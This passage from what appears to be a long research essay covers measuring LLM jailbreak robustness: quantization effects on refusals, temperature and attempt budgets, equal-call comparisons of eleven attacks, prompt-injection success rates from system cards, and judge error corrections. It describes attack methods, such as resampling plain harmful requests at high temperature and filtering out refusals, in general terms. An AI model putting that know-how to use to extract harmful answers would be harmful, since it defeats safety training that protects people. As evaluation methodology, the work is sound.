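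A tester can check whether a closed endpoint has changed by comparing its current outputs with its earlier ones. At a temperature near zero, a model nearly always starts its answer to a given input with the same token. For some inputs, though, the top two tokens are almost equally likely, and a tiny change in the weights can change which one ranks first. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues find such inputs by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Later they send the same inputs again and check whether the mix of answers has changed. They tested the method on 131 endpoints, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods with the same limited access. If an API also reports the probability of each token, the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) can detect a single step of further training.

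Running such a check before and after a jailbreak test would show whether the model changed partway through, but not whether the endpoint ever served the model the provider named or whether a change affected refusals. With harmless inputs, the check would probably also miss a change to a filter that acts only on dangerous requests.

Cryptographic proofs can also show which computation a provider ran, but they need the provider's cooperation. Gao, Liang and Guestrin noted in 2024 that one such proof took 41 minutes per prediction, even for a small image model. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by auditing only a small fraction of requests, and reports a slowdown of under 1%.

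### What quantization does to refusals

A tester can't tell whether a host's copy of a model refuses less just from knowing that it is a 4-bit copy. Four studies from June and November 2026 measured this, all on small models. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with 3 to 4 billion. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested two sizes of Qwen3. In the table, GPTQ, AWQ and Q4_K_M are different methods of rounding weights to about 4 bits.

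| Study | Model | Precision | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Llama 3.2 1B | 4-bit (GPTQ) | Refusals fell by 68 points |
| Kadadekar | All six models | 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | Refusals moved by less than 3 points |
| Kaya | Llama 3.2 3B | 4-bit | Compliance with jailbreaks fell from 45.0% to 34.8% |
| Kaya | Qwen2.5 3B | 4-bit | Harmful answers rose from 18.0% to 24.2% when the tester supplied the start of the reply |
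| Abbas and colleagues | Eight models, pooled | 4-bit | Harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 4-bit (INT4) | Harmful compliance rose from 14.7% to 19.0% |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 4-bit (AWQ) | Harmful compliance fell from 14.7% to 11.0% |

Only Kaya's figures come from jailbreaks. The other three studies used plain harmful requests, so they show what happens to ordinary refusals and give only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

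4-bit quantization does not have one consistent effect on refusals. Kadadekar found that in 7 of 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points while text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved. A host that checked only quality would have approved all seven. Refusals rose in Kaya's Llama copy, but it wasn't safer in a useful sense, because it also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks.

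Some of the measured changes are weaker evidence than they seem. The 4.3-point rise for Qwen3 4B is based on 300 requests and is only about 1.4 standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent samples. On the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, Agnihotri and colleagues measured a rise of almost 21 points at INT4, but the share of incoherent answers also rose, from 3% to 42%, so much of the 21-point rise may be repetitive text that the judge counted as compliance. The 2.6-point average from Abbas and colleagues, however, hides large differences between models. At 4 bits, non-refusals rose by 18.5 points on SmolLM2 1.7B and by less than one point on Qwen2.5 1.5B.

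A host can also round numbers other than the weights. A running model stores intermediate results for the conversation so far in the KV cache. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that refusals broke down in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters when this cache used 4 bits. However, Abbas and colleagues cite work by Chen and others in which compressing the cache of Qwen2.5 3B lowered refusals when a keyword search counted them but not when a classifier did. A host can change the cache's precision while using the original weights, so "16-bit weights" does not fully describe an endpoint.

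### Separating the effect from noise

Kaya's study tests most carefully whether such shifts are real. Kaya first compared each original model with an 8-bit copy, whose general ability was practically unchanged. The wording of most answers changed, and the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of the prompts, but the overall rate of harmful answers moved by no more than 1.2 points. Changed verdicts on individual prompts are therefore poor evidence that quantization has weakened a model. A tester should instead compare the net change in the rate with the change seen in a copy that ought to behave like the original.

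Kaya then tested whether any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding would have the same effect. Kaya made copies with rounding errors of the same size but in a different pattern, either by shuffling the errors among nearby weights or by replacing them with random noise. The average shift was 0.4 points for Qwen2.5 and −1.1 points for Llama, neither distinguishable from zero. Reversing the sign of every original error reversed the direction of both estimated shifts, and halving or doubling the errors changed the effect roughly in proportion.

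So the two shifts came from the exact pattern of rounding, and two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently. Q4_K_M, for example, produced no significant shift in either model. A tester can't predict the effect from the number of bits and has to run the same prompts on the copy and the original.

Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows, since no 8-bit copy in that study shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests. However, Abbas and colleagues found that SmolLM2 1.7B refused about 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests at 8 bits. They also found that, with a common 8-bit method, a model's answers depend on which other requests the server processes in the same batch. When they shuffled the order of 520 requests to SmolLM2 1.7B, 35 responses switched between refusal and compliance, though the overall refusal rate barely changed.

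### When precision can change a ranking

Shifts of one to three points, which are typical of the 8-bit and Q4_K_M results, are too small to matter in most rankings. On ClearHarm's 179 requests, two equally robust models with attack success rates near 50% can differ by about ten points by chance. Small shifts matter even less when the gap between models is very large. On this evidence, CAISI's use of a self-hosted 8-bit copy of GLM-5.2 probably had little effect on its results, though GLM-5.2 is far larger than any model in the four studies.

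Unlike sampling error, a shift from rounding doesn't shrink with more requests. With 5,000 requests, the margin of sampling error falls to about two points, so a three-point shift could decide a close ranking. The 4-bit results are more worrying because shifts of ten points or more can reorder models even in a small test.

For a weights-only comparison, testers should run each open-weight model at the precision in which its developer released it. If they can't, they can run the same prompts on both versions and check whether the difference is small enough to ignore. Kaya treats two versions as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within five points of zero. That margin would be strict enough for comparing models 20 points apart, but not models four points apart. For an as-deployed comparison, testers should use the host's own copy and report the host, the precision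 and the date. In a full-access comparison, the attacker can download several copies and use whichever refuses least.

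## Sampling settings and the number of attempts

Sampling settings affect how often a model refuses a given prompt, even when the tester knows exactly which copy of the model is running. How much this matters depends on how many attempts an attacker gets.

### Which settings a tester can choose

Before writing each token, a model gives every candidate $i$ a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

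$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. Suppose a model can open its reply only with a refusal or with agreement, and at $T = 1$ the chances are 98% and 2%. The chance of agreement rises to 12.5% at $T = 2$ and falls to about 0.04% at $T = 0.5$. At $T = 0$, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

A second setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share. If that share is 95%, the group in this example (at a temperature of 1) contains only the refusal, so the model never agrees, however often the attacker asks. Top-k is similar but keeps a fixed number of tokens.

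Greedy decoding makes results easier to repeat, but it misses harmful answers that are only slightly less likely than a refusal. For example, it made Llama 2 7B look safer in tests by Park and colleagues. Even with greedy decoding, results can vary between runs. When Chouldechova and colleagues restricted a model to the most likely token at each step, they occasionally got different answers to the same prompt, possibly because they had split the model across several processors and used low-precision arithmetic.

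Testers also limit output length. A low limit can cut off an answer before the harmful part, and a reasoning model may use up its allowance before it writes anything visible. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) allowed ordinary models 1,024 tokens and reasoning models 3,072, then showed the judge at most the first 1,024 tokens of the visible answer. Longer answers can also distort the score. The HarmBench team found that measured attack success fell as models wrote more tokens. Extra text at the end rarely makes a harmful answer harmless, so Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's error rate changes with length.

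The level of reasoning is often adjustable too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes an API setting called "effort", which trades thoroughness against time and cost. It defaults to high and can also be set to medium or low, according to the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says customers can set the effort level on that newer model as well.

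More reasoning doesn't reliably make a model more robust. The clearest evidence comes from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a malicious instruction in material that an AI agent reads for its user, such as a web page. In Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, an automated attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 14.2% of single attempts when the model used extended thinking (longer reasoning before it answers) and on 28.4% when it didn't. When Anthropic repeated the test with a stronger attacker for the Opus 4.6 card, the attacker succeeded more often with extended thinking (41.8%) than without it (19.0%). By 200 attempts, the two modes were level in both tests.

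With a hosted service, the tester has to check each endpoint's documentation on the date of the test to see which of these settings are available. It also helps to check that a setting works, for example by sending one harmless prompt 20 times and seeing how much the answers vary. He and colleagues used the highest reasoning level that each interface offered. This is a sensible rule, but "high" at one company may mean far more reasoning than at another.

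### How extra attempts change a ranking

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Suppose model A has a 2% chance of helping with any harmful request each time someone asks, while model B always helps with 5% of the requests and never helps with the rest.

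| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 5% |

Model A is safer at one or two attempts, and model B is safer from the third attempt on. A is therefore the better choice if the concern is casual users who give up after a refusal. B is usually the better choice if the concern is a persistent attacker, unless the 5% includes the most serious requests.

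It is often hard to tell which quantity a study measured. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the term "top-1" has two meanings. In one study it is the share of requests for which at least one prompt succeeds, while in another it is the score of the single best prompt across all requests. If ten prompts each work on a different tenth of the requests, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 10%.

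### The best of 392 samples against one

Decoding settings can greatly affect how often a jailbreak succeeds. In a 2023 study, Huang and colleagues varied only these settings and left each harmful request unchanged. They reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for an established attack that optimises the wording of the prompt.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the comparison between Huang and colleagues' method and the established attack used unequal numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. The established attack was allowed one answer per request. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The established attack had already produced 500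 candidate prompts for each request, so a more even comparison could have tried 392 of them.

They then tested whether the decoding settings themselves made the model less safe by running the same 100 requests on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. They sampled 49 answers per request under each setting and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0 to the original range. On the 13B model, the one-try success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. On the 7B model, it rose more clearly with temperature. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries increased much more.

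A higher temperature can raise the best-of-49 rate without changing the average because it spreads the successes over more requests. In an extreme case, a model at a low temperature might always answer 20% of the requests and never answer the others, so it would score 20% with any number of tries. If a higher temperature gave every request a 20% chance instead, the one-try score would still be 20%, but nearly every request would succeed within 49 tries. The real data were less extreme. Many requests became less likely to succeed at higher temperatures, while others went from almost no chance to a small one.

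Under this way of counting, attackers may not need a jailbreak to get a high score. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 requests from the study by Chu and colleagues and sent each one to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times in plain words, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests, while Chu and colleagues had measured 31% with one try. The best jailbreak Chu and colleagues tested on this model, also with about 50 tries, had scored 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%.

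The 83% comes from a different judge than the other figures, so the comparison isn't exact. A best-of-50 score also magnifies judging errors. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful, a model that always answers safely will appear to fail on about 39% of requests.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how often current models would comply if a request were simply repeated. Tests of current models still need a baseline with as many attempts as the jailbreak gets, like the one Struppek and colleagues used.

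### Claude Opus 4.5 at one, ten and a hundred attempts

For the Opus 4.5 system card, the security company Gray Swan measured attack success after one, ten and 100 attempts. Its attacks on AI agents came from a public competition, and it chose ones that had worked on several models. They included jailbreaks, direct prompt injections (which come from the user) and indirect ones (which are hidden in outside material). The figures below come from *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025), which transcribes a bar chart from Anthropic's launch announcement of November 2025. That chart appears to show the card's combined results. All five models had reasoning switched on.

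| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

Opus 4.5 comes first at every budget, but the size of its lead depends on the number of attempts. Gemini's rate is 2.7 times that of Opus at one attempt and 1.5 times at 100, while the gap grows from 8 to 29 percentage points. GPT-5.1 and Gemini are level at one attempt and four points apart at 100. The chart has no open-weight models, so we can't tell from it how they would compare.

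The one-attempt figures also can't predict the others. If Opus had a 4.7% chance of failing on every attempt in every scenario, the formula would give 38% at ten attempts and 99% at 100. The actual rates were lower, probably because some scenarios were much harder for the attacker than others. When the chance of success varies between requests, the score at $K$ attempts is

$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^K\big],$$

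where the average is over requests. This can't exceed the figure obtained by putting the average $p$ into the simpler formula, and it can be far lower. In a browser test from the Opus 4.6 card, with ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios, injections against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking succeeded on 6.4% of attempts. The simpler formula would predict at least one success in 48% of scenarios, but Anthropic recorded one in only 18.8%.

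A tester who wants the score at 100 attempts therefore has to make about 100 attempts, but the same run also gives the scores for smaller budgets. If $c$ of $n$ recorded attempts at a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $k$ would include a success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Two successes in 100 attempts give an estimated 19% chance of at least one success in ten. This estimate assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who learns from each reply. Extrapolating from a few attempts to many is much riskier. Ten failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate of 26% per attempt, which would make at least one success within 100 attempts almost certain.

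The number of attempts also doesn't measure their quality. In the first version of Anthropic's computer-use test, the automated attacker failed against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking even after 200 attempts at each goal. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger attacker, and the success rate against the same model with the same number of attempts rose from 0% to 78.6%. All the 200-attempt rates in this test are multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that it had only 14 goals. A single goal would then move the score by about seven percentage points. Even with that much noise, the increase from 0 to about 11 of 14 goals is real.

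The type of attack and the grading also matter. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic dropped the direct attacks from Gray Swan's benchmark and used corrected grading. The rate for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts fell from 63.0% in the launch chart to 16.5%. Comparing the 63.0% with a rival's later score on indirect attacks would be the same mistake as comparing a rate at 100 attempts with a rate at one.

### Eleven attacks with equal numbers of calls

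He et al. tried to remove the difference in budgets by giving each attack the same number of calls to the target model. Every answer the model generates counts as one call, including refusals, blocked answers and answers from any practice runs the attack needs. An attack stops working on a request after its first success or when the calls run out. They tested 11 existing attacks this way on five models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of gpt-oss, and GPT-4o.

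Three of the attacks use a short list of fixed prompts, which runs out after five or eight calls. The other eight can keep generating new attempts. The table shows four of those eight, with success rates averaged over the five models on 100 harmful requests.

| How the attack works | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes random changes to the text | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
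| Searches a branching tree of prompts | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Revises one prompt after each reply | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |
| Builds a varied collection of prompts | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |

The attack that revises one prompt ranked last of the eight attacks at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. Random changes, which need no second AI model to write the prompts, overtook the tree search at some point after 30 calls. One attack, which rewrites the request and places it inside another task, led throughout, rising from 40.4% at one call to 99.4% at 100. A set of eight fixed prompts reached 91.2%, more than any attack except that one reached with 100 calls.

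He and colleagues ran the target models at temperature zero, so resending an identical prompt would have gained almost nothing. The extra calls helped because the attacks kept changing the prompt. At a higher temperature, some of the curves might rise faster.

Even when every model gets the same number of calls, which one looks more robust can depend on the attack. In a separate test with 20 calls and GPT-4o as the judge, the tree search succeeded on 31% of requests to gpt-oss-120b and 50% of those to GPT-5. With the leading attack from the first test, the rates were 83% and 31%. A tester who used only the tree search could have concluded that OpenAI's open-weight model was clearly safer than its closed one, while a tester who used only the other attack could have concluded the opposite.

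Counting calls can separate two models when the attack success rates against both are close to 100%. On 200 HarmBench requests, the leading attack eventually succeeded 97.0% of the time against gpt-oss-120b and 98.5% against GPT-4o, but it needed an average of 7.1 calls for gpt-oss-120b and 3.8 for GPT-4o. This measure resembles AISI's use of expert time. Its advantage is that anyone can count calls, but the result depends on one automated attack.

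The attacks' results also depended on the model that wrote their prompts. When He and colleagues replaced one small open-weight attacker model with another of about the same size, most of the averages on HarmBench moved by about five points or less, but one rose from 27.7% to 49.0%. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of harmful requests, but not for the choice of attacker model or the randomness of rerunning an attack. Small differences between attacks at a single budget are therefore weak evidence.

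### Equal tries, equal tokens and equal money

Two models can get the same number of attempts and still use very different amounts of text and money. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on a coding benchmark with 76% fewer output tokens. At launch, a million output tokens cost $25 on Opus and $15 on Sonnet. Suppose the same ratio held in a jailbreak test, so that Sonnet wrote 1,000 tokens per attempt and Opus wrote 240. Ignoring the cost of the prompts, a budget that covers 100 attempts on Sonnet would allow the following on Opus:

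| What the tester keeps equal | Attempts on Sonnet 4.5 | Attempts on Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tries | 100 | 100 |
| Output tokens | 100 | 417 |
| Money spent on output | 100 | 250 |

Opus would look more vulnerable under the second and third budgets only because the attacker gets more attempts. The ratio in a real test could be quite different, since a refusal may take a few dozen tokens and a harmful answer a thousand. A model that refuses briefly costs less per attempt, so a fixed money budget buys more attempts against it and makes it look more vulnerable.

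Comparing models on an equal budget can also favour the more expensive one. Haiku 4.5 cost a fifth as much per token as Opus 4.5, for both input and output, so with answers of equal length, the same money would buy five times as many attempts on Haiku. This may reflect what an attacker faces, but the result depends on the companies' pricing as well as their safety training. A price cut would lower a model's measured robustness even if the model itself had not changed.

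The attacker's own computing further complicates the comparison, because many automated attacks use a second model to write prompts. To reach a 60% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, the leading attack in the study by He and colleagues needed a budget of only one call to the target, but made 17.5 calls to its attacker model per request. The attack that revises one prompt needed a budget of 13 target calls, but made only 7.1 attacker calls per request. The first attack is better for someone with limited access to the target, while the second may require less computing for someone who can query the target freely.

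Some researchers add up all the computation on both sides instead. This works when the weights are public, but outsiders generally don't know how much computation a closed model uses. FAR.AI puts a dollar cost on a jailbreak, which at least applies to both kinds of model. He and colleagues prefer to count target calls because every attack needs them and anyone can observe them. They acknowledge that a call count doesn't include tokens, prices or the human work of writing good prompts. They also tested only single messages. In a longer conversation, a tester would have to decide whether to count each turn or the whole conversation as one attempt.

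They also count calls because hosted services limit them, so an attacker with one account may not be able to make 100 attempts per request across a long list. An attacker who runs the model themselves has no such limit. If an open-weight model gives a harmful answer to a request once in a thousand tries, the chance of getting one within 100 attempts is about 10%. An attacker who made 10,000 attempts would almost certainly get the answer, and could use a simple program to discard the refusals.

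## How the judge changes the score

The simplest kind of judge is a program that searches for refusal phrases, which an attacker might also use to discard refusals. Helm and colleagues used one in their tests of system prompts. Most testers now use language models as judges, because phrase searches are crude and human judges are expensive. Judges differ in what they count as success and in how often they make mistakes, and either difference can change which model looks safer.

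### What counts as success

| Judge | How it decides | What usually counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | Searches for refusal phrases | The answer contains none |
| Trained classifier | A model trained on labelled examples sorts the answer | The answer resembles the harmful examples |
| Prompted model | A general-purpose model follows written instructions | The answer gives relevant, detailed help |
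| Rubric | A person or model grades the answer on a written scale | The grade is above a cutoff |
| Human | A person reads the request and the answer | The answer complies or, if an expert checks it, would work |

Suppose someone uses a jailbreak to request a phishing website from three models. One replies with a history of phishing, another lists the usual parts of a fake bank page, and the third writes a working page. A keyword rule counts all three replies as successes. A model prompted to judge the replies would probably count the last two, and an expert who tests the page might count only the working page.

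The strictest standard counts a jailbreak as successful only if the model's help is correct. Under that standard, a model that complies but gives a wrong answer will look robust, so a small open-weight model could appear safer than a large closed one just because it is less capable. A weights-only comparison is meant to measure refusal training, so its judge should count any attempt to comply as a success, even if the answer is wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a large audit of automated judges, used this looser standard. Its human labellers could count malicious code as harmful even if the code wouldn't run.

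Usefulness matters more in the other two comparisons, because a wrong answer gives an attacker little. Mei and colleagues and Yan and colleagues, both cited in the audit, found that many apparent jailbreaks contain invented or useless instructions. A compliance standard and a usefulness standard can therefore give quite different rates for the same answers.

Under either standard, the score also depends on how partial answers are counted. The labellers in the audit used a five-level scale and counted everything from level 3 up as harmful, where level 3 means some relevant information with significant caveats or missing steps. Park and colleagues, who studied the effect of system prompts, had GPT-4 grade answers from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a success. The same partial answer could therefore count as a successful jailbreak in the audit but not in their study.

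*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* shows how much the cutoff for a successful jailbreak matters. Its judge, Gemma 3 12B, graded each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and grades above the cutoff counted as successes.

| Cutoff | Plain harmful questions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.4% | 38.4% |
| 0.2 | 22.5% | 35.6% |
| 0.5 | 13.8% | 25.0% |
| 0.8 | 9.2% | 17.5% |

The paper used a cutoff of 0 for its main results, although its instructions to the judge describe answers graded up to 0.2 as containing no harmful content. About four points of the 26.4% come from answers that were safe by those instructions. The attack adds 8 to 13 points at every cutoff in the table, so the finding that it works doesn't depend on the cutoff. A comparison between models might depend on it, because two closed models in the study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, received mostly low grades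 when they scored above zero. A cutoff of 0 would count many mild answers against them.

It is best to record the grade of every answer and publish two rates, one for any harmful help and one for full compliance. Readers can then distinguish a model that often gives partial help from one that rarely fails but complies fully when it does.

Some models help with only the safe part of a risky request. A model asked about a poison, for example, might explain which symptoms need urgent treatment but not how to make the poison. This should count as a failed attack, but a keyword rule will count it as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers increasingly question whether safety should mean refusal at all, and cite a 2025 proposal to train models on the safety of their output instead. A judge should score an answer by whether it would help someone do the harm, whatever its tone.

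A comparison needs a separate rule for whether the judge scores visible reasoning. Anyone running an open-weight reasoning model can read all of its reasoning, while many hosted services hide or summarise that text. Suppose an open-weight model gives a harmful final answer to 20 of 100 attacks, and in another 15 it works out the harmful content in its reasoning and then refuses. The attack success rate is 20% if the judge reads only final answers and 35% if it also reads the reasoning.

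The right figure for as-deployed and full-access comparisons is 35%, because the attacker can read the reasoning. A weights-only comparison should use 20%, since a closed model may have written similar reasoning that the tester can't see. The tester can still report the other 15 cases separately.

### The effect of judging errors

Even with a clear definition of success, the judge will misclassify some answers. As before, let $\alpha$ be the true probability that an attack succeeds. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

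The judge's successes come from two groups. A share $\alpha$ of attacks truly succeed, and the judge counts a fraction TPR of them. The remaining share, $1-\alpha$, fail, and the judge counts a fraction FPR of those. With one attempt per request, the expected score is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still be unfair to one of them. In their example, half the attacks on each model truly succeed, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly.

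| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

When half of each model's answers are harmful, the measured harmful rate is $0.76\times0.5+0.16\times0.5=0.46$ for model A and $0.90\times0.5+0.30\times0.5=0.60$ for model B. The scores differ because the judge misses more of A's harmful answers and wrongly flags more of B's safe ones. Testing more requests would only make this false 14-point gap look more certain.

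A judge with the same error rates on both models does less damage. The expected gap is then

$$(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_A-\alpha_B),$$

which is smaller than the true gap but has the same sign, provided that TPR is greater than FPR. A mediocre judge can therefore still put models in the right order on average if its mistakes are spread evenly.

False positives matter most for robust models because nearly all of their answers are safe. If attacks truly succeed on 2% of requests and the judge has the error rates from the model A column, the expected score is about 17%. Halving the true rate to 1% would barely change the score.

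It is also misleading to describe judge error as a fixed margin. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of long jailbreak conversations, estimated a false-positive rate of 12% and a false-negative rate of 15% for its judge, and put the resulting error in the success rate at about 2.5 points either way. But the formula gives an average error of

$$0.12(1-\alpha)-0.15\,\alpha,$$

which is 12 points too high when no attack works and 15 points too low when every attack does. It stays within 2.5 points only if the true rate is between about 35% and 54%.

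### Correcting the score

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

For model A, this gives $(0.46-0.16)/(0.76-0.16)=0.5$. For model B, it gives $(0.60-0.30)/(0.90-0.30)=0.5$, so the false gap disappears. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

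*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, the denominator is only 0.1, so a one-point change in the measured score moves the corrected one by ten points. If they are equal, the score contains no information about $\alpha$ and the formula divides by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that TPR must exceed FPR, meaning that the judge does better than guessing. The formula can also return impossible values. For example, a measured score of 10% with an FPR of 12% gives a negative success rate.

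The tester has to estimate the judge's error rates by having people label some of the answers, which adds uncertainty. Suppose people label 100 of model A's answers and find 50 harmful and 50 safe. Even if the measured score of 46% were exact, the corrected rate of 50% would have a 95% margin of about 13 points either way. If the tester corrects model B in the same way, the margin on the difference between the models is about 18 points. Reducing one model's margin to five points would take nearly 700 labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty, and a way to choose which answers to label to narrow the interval.

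Estimating the error rates once and using them for every model saves work, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that this assumes the judge makes the same errors on all of them. Results from Park and colleagues suggest that this assumption can fail badly. Their keyword rule wrongly flagged 53.2% of safe answers in a labelled sample and caught 86.8% of harmful ones. The same rule gave Llama 2 7B scores of 0% on two other lists of requests. Putting these numbers into the correction would give a "true" success rate of minus 158%. A score of 0% means the rule flagged none of Llama 2's safe answers in those tests, so its error rate must depend on the model, the requests, or both.

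Another method starts with the share of labelled answers that people called harmful, then adds the judge's rate on the full test minus its rate on the labelled sample. If people call 30% of the sample harmful, and the judge flags 35% of the sample but only 33% of the full test, the estimate is 28%. The tester can give this adjustment less weight when the judge is poor, and so rely almost entirely on the human labels. This method avoids the small denominator, but it needs labelled answers from each model.

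For a robust model, it may be enough to have people review every answer the judge flags. A score of 17% on 200 requests is only 34 answers. Reviewing them removes the false positives, which account for most of the error when few attacks succeed, but doesn't find the harmful answers the judge missed.

### How much judges disagree

*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (July 2026) compares how four judges scored the same answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

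| Judge | Plain harmful questions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 24.8% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.9% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 5.7% | 18.1% |

If one study used Gemma as the judge and another used the moderation service, their results on plain questions would differ by 27 points even if the answers were identical. The attack raises the success rate under all four judges, but the size of the increase ranges from 12 points with the moderation service to 30 points with Gemma, compared with 22 points from the human raters.

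In August 2026, Park and colleagues compared a keyword rule and GPT-4 with human labels before choosing GPT-4 as their main judge. Three experts labelled 100 answers, and the majority decided each case.

| | Keyword rule | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts | 62% | 92% |
| False-positive rate | 53.2% | 4.8% |
| False-negative rate | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Implied ASR | 66% | 36% |

The error rates imply that the experts called 38 of the 100 answers harmful. GPT-4 disagreed with them on eight answers (92% agreement), but its rate of 36% is only two points lower than theirs because its three false positives partly offset its five misses. A much more robust model would produce few harmful answers for GPT-4 to miss, so the misses wouldn't offset the false positives.

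Other judges also disagree on individual answers. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that its judges' verdicts had only a moderate positive correlation, even between judges of the same style, and it warns against treating the success rate measured by any single judge as the truth.

A judge can give stable results and still be inaccurate. In *LatentBreak* (2025), the HarmBench classifier gave nearly the same success rates across three runs, while a GPT-4 judge varied more and produced more false positives. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the HarmBench classifier and three other safety judges performed close to chance on a set of difficult answers.

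That audit shows that judges do badly on hard cases, but it doesn't measure their error rates over a whole test. People labeled 6,642 answers from four open-weight models, all of which another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This filter left out most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify.

People agreed that only 1,437 of the flagged answers, or about 22%, were harmful. Many of the false positives came from attacks that generate a large number of answers and stop when the judge flags one. In one comparison, the researchers multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the share of its flagged answers that were truly harmful, and the attack with the highest reported rate then had the lowest. This adjustment removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful answers the judge missed. The result is $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha$, where $\mathrm{TPR}$ is the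 share of harmful answers the judge flags and $\alpha$ is the true success rate, so it is usually below the true rate.

Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. For some requests in the audit, almost all the judges agreed with each other but not with the human labels. When all the other judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining one tended to be wrong too. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy from 57% to 70%, but a test limited to such requests covers a narrower range of harm.

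### Whether the ranking survives

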